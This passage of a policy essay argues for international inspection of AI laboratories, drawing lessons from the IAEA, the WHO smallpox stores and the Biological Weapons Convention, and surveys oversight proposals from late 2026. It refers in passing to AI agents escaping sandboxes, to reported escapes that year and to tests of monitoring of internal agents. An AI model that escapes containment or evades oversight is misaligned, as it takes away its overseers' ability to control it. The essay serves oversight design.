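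States would join to get advanced chips. Under a companion treaty modelled on the NPT, members would sell large quantities of these chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them before breaking the rules would soon fall behind. Belfield expects the members to be American allies and probably not China, because of mutual suspicion and existing American export controls on chips.

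Critics object that states do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that testing will supply evidence on which states can agree, that training is a physical process even if its product is intangible, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The second answer is the strongest, though it covers the making of models and not their theft. On the third, Hatz finds that most scholars who discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits, including the original IAEA's trouble with enforcement, and that many conclude the IAEA should not be copied directly. Hickey, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, draws on a missile treaty to argue that inspectors need permitted and forbidden systems to look different, so it may help to design them that way from the start.

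Two other features of the IAEA deserve more caution than Belfield gives them. Its statute, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, requires the agency both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and, "so far as it is able", to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. The United States once had an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. The IAEA also took a long time to develop its present inspections. States agreed on the model for them only in the early 1970s, about 13 years after the agency's founding. Belfield accepts that an AI agency could take years or decades, a delay that may have seemed acceptable in 2024.

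### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would permit advanced AI under certain conditions. A safety institute would examine each model above a compute threshold at set intervals during training, with access to the model's internal workings. If the institute judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and it would have to include the United States and China.

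Unlike MAGIC and CIGI's design, it makes no exception for an international research institute, so a joint laboratory would face the same auditors as everyone else. This is a good rule even if the laboratory gets special permission to train dangerous models, because that permission doesn't remove the need for inspection.

Scholefield and colleagues rank the ways of checking compliance by how feasible they are now. Customs and financial records come first, then satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and controls built into chips come last. Inspections could be routine, or a member could demand one when it suspects cheating, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. (In that treaty's first 25 years, nobody did.)

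The weak point is the reliance on national institutes to judge safety. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. The institutes would also be judging their own countries' companies. Secrecy may prevent a foreign institute from repeating the most sensitive tests, so China would have to trust the United States' verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might do the inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave enforcement to the states.

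### The two smallpox stores

In one case, smallpox, an international body already oversees research on something extremely dangerous in a sealed laboratory. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The next year Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the virus and died.

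An official inquiry found that inspectors had visited Henry Bedson's laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) had told Bedson, who headed the laboratory, that the building did not meet WHO standards, but recommended only a few changes in procedure and had no power to stop the work. A British advisory group had inspected twice and let the work continue. Bedson had also told WHO that the laboratory was handling less virus each year, when it was handling more because he wanted to finish before it closed. The inspectors had relied on his declaration without checking it.

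Since 1984, after other countries destroyed their samples or gave them up, only two places have officially held live smallpox virus, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Russia. The Russian stock was kept in Moscow until 1994, when it moved to Vector, a research centre in Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO sends international teams to inspect both sites, normally every two years, and publishes their reports. In the rounds before the COVID-19 pandemic, the teams judged both sites safe and gave each a list of things to improve. However, inspectors see only the conditions during the week of their visit. In September 2019, a gas explosion during repairs at Vector burned a worker and broke windows. The authorities said that part of the building held no dangerous pathogens.

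A WHO committee of outside experts also reviews each proposal to use live virus, and meets every year to discuss the results. It approves work only for a public health need, such as drugs, vaccines or tests. A joint AI laboratory could copy this review process almost unchanged for its most dangerous types of experiment.

WHO owns neither the smallpox virus nor the laboratories that hold it, so the United States or Russia could refuse the next inspection team. Both have kept cooperating even when relations between them were very bad, probably because each wants to know what the other is doing. But neither would gain much from cheating, since nobody makes money from smallpox and the virus would also endanger the country that cheated. The owner of a powerful AI model would have far more reason to hide something.

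The arrangement was meant to be temporary. Experts advising WHO recommended destroying the virus by the end of 1993, and then by June 1995. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO's members vote, scheduled the destruction for June 1999. A month before that date it allowed research until 2002, and in 2002 it extended the permission without a deadline. It debated the matter again in 2011 and 2014 but set no date, and the virus has still not been destroyed.

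The researchers had real reasons for wanting more time. Their work contributed to tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved in the United States for smallpox. But the default also favoured them, because the laboratories kept the virus unless the Assembly agreed to destroy it. A treaty that lets a laboratory keep a dangerous AI model should instead end that permission on a fixed date unless the members vote to renew it.

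Even destroying both stocks would no longer rule out the return of smallpox. Scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s, and its roughly 186,000 letters take up less than 50 kilobytes. WHO forbids other laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the genome as DNA. In 2018, however, a Canadian team reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA pieces bought by mail for about $100,000. Controlling smallpox is now partly a matter of controlling information, while controlling model weights is entirely so. WHO's inspectors still do useful work at the two stocks, but they can no longer account for all the smallpox that might exist.

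### Laboratories that nobody inspects

No international body regularly inspects the world's other BSL-4 laboratories. National regulators oversee them, some strictly and some hardly at all. WHO can ask to visit but cannot insist. In July 2021, WHO proposed auditing laboratories in Wuhan as part of its search for the origin of COVID-19, and China refused.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in which the Vector laboratory worked on smallpox. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

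From 1995, negotiators worked on a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. Belfield notes that the American drug industry had lobbied against inspections for fear of losing trade secrets. Since then, members have relied on voluntary yearly reports that list, among other things, their maximum-containment laboratories, but only about half of members submit one. A working group set up in December 2022 has taken up verification again.

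Inspecting AI would be more like inspecting biology than nuclear energy. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and little about the equipment shows which. Inspectors might also see companies' secrets. The United States raised both objections in 2001 when it rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and both would come up again in talks about AI inspections. The best available answer to the second is a check on chips that reveals nothing about what they compute.

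### What an AI inspector would need

An inspector who can only question a model, as a customer does, sees only the abilities that its answers reveal. To check for hidden abilities, the inspector needs the model's weights, the record of its training and permission to train it further. The inspector also has to interview staff in private and arrive without warning. This access makes inspectors a security risk, since any of them could pass on secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did from Los Alamos. A laboratory can limit the risk by making inspectors work in pairs on its own machines and take away only a report that both sides have read.

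Few people are able to do this work. Since 1980 all new IAEA inspectors have trained at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, because they can practise measuring plutonium there. AI inspectors would likewise have to learn from the companies that build the models, and those companies pay far more than any international body. Stein and colleagues, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, propose that private auditors run standard tests from outside and that officials with security clearances do the work that requires access to a model's internals.

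The laboratory must not choose or pay its inspectors. Even letting it reject individual inspectors can do harm. States can refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the most experienced ones assigned to it. An AI treaty could limit members to a few objections a year.

Neither the IAEA nor WHO can order a facility to stop work. If the IAEA finds a violation, its board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish still applies. An AI agent escaping its sandbox would not leave time for diplomacy, as a bomb programme usually does, so an inspector on site should be able to use the laboratory's halt order directly. Like a stop ordered by a member state, the inspector's halt could lapse after a few days unless the members vote to extend it.

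Finally, the laboratory must have a duty to report accidents. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states agreed on a convention requiring them to report such accidents promptly. International health rules give governments 24 hours to notify WHO of a possible international emergency. An escaped AI system emits nothing that other countries' instruments would detect, so those countries may depend entirely on the laboratory to tell them.

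A reporting rule needs a definition of an accident, because people under pressure will otherwise decide that nothing counts as one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers a good definition. Under the proposed regime, a developer writes a safety case about threats to national security before release. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case, and the developer must report it to the government within 24 hours. For example, if the case includes the claim that no model can reach the internet, it is an incident when a model does so for one minute, even if it does no harm. The same definition would work for a laboratory that releases nothing, if it writes the case before the experiment.

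### Outside oversight in late 2026

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the letter concerned AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and the signatories thought companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted developers to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that developers would report every containment failure to the body, which would eventually publish the reports so that others could learn from them.

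This is a modest request by the standards of 1946, since the body would own nothing and forbid no research. The register would need little more than a duty to report and a small staff, and it would supply figures on AI escapes that nobody has now. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. He may be right, but containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures, such as the leak at Pirbright.

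*Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the letter followed one in September in which more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading AI companies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release, and would also collect incident reports.

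An accord signed at the White House in September commits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to safety measures, but Reuters notes that these are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism. In early December the White House announced that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply.

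Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Neither the Paris Call nor his request is legally binding.

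Voluntary inspection can find faults, as it did when OpenAI let METR test the monitoring of its internal AI agents. But it lasts only as long as everyone involved, including governments, consents. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. It lifted the block on 11 October.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers who offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess risks and report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission demand access to a model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The escapes of July and September happened at that stage, and a joint laboratory's models would stay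 at that stage if they were never released.
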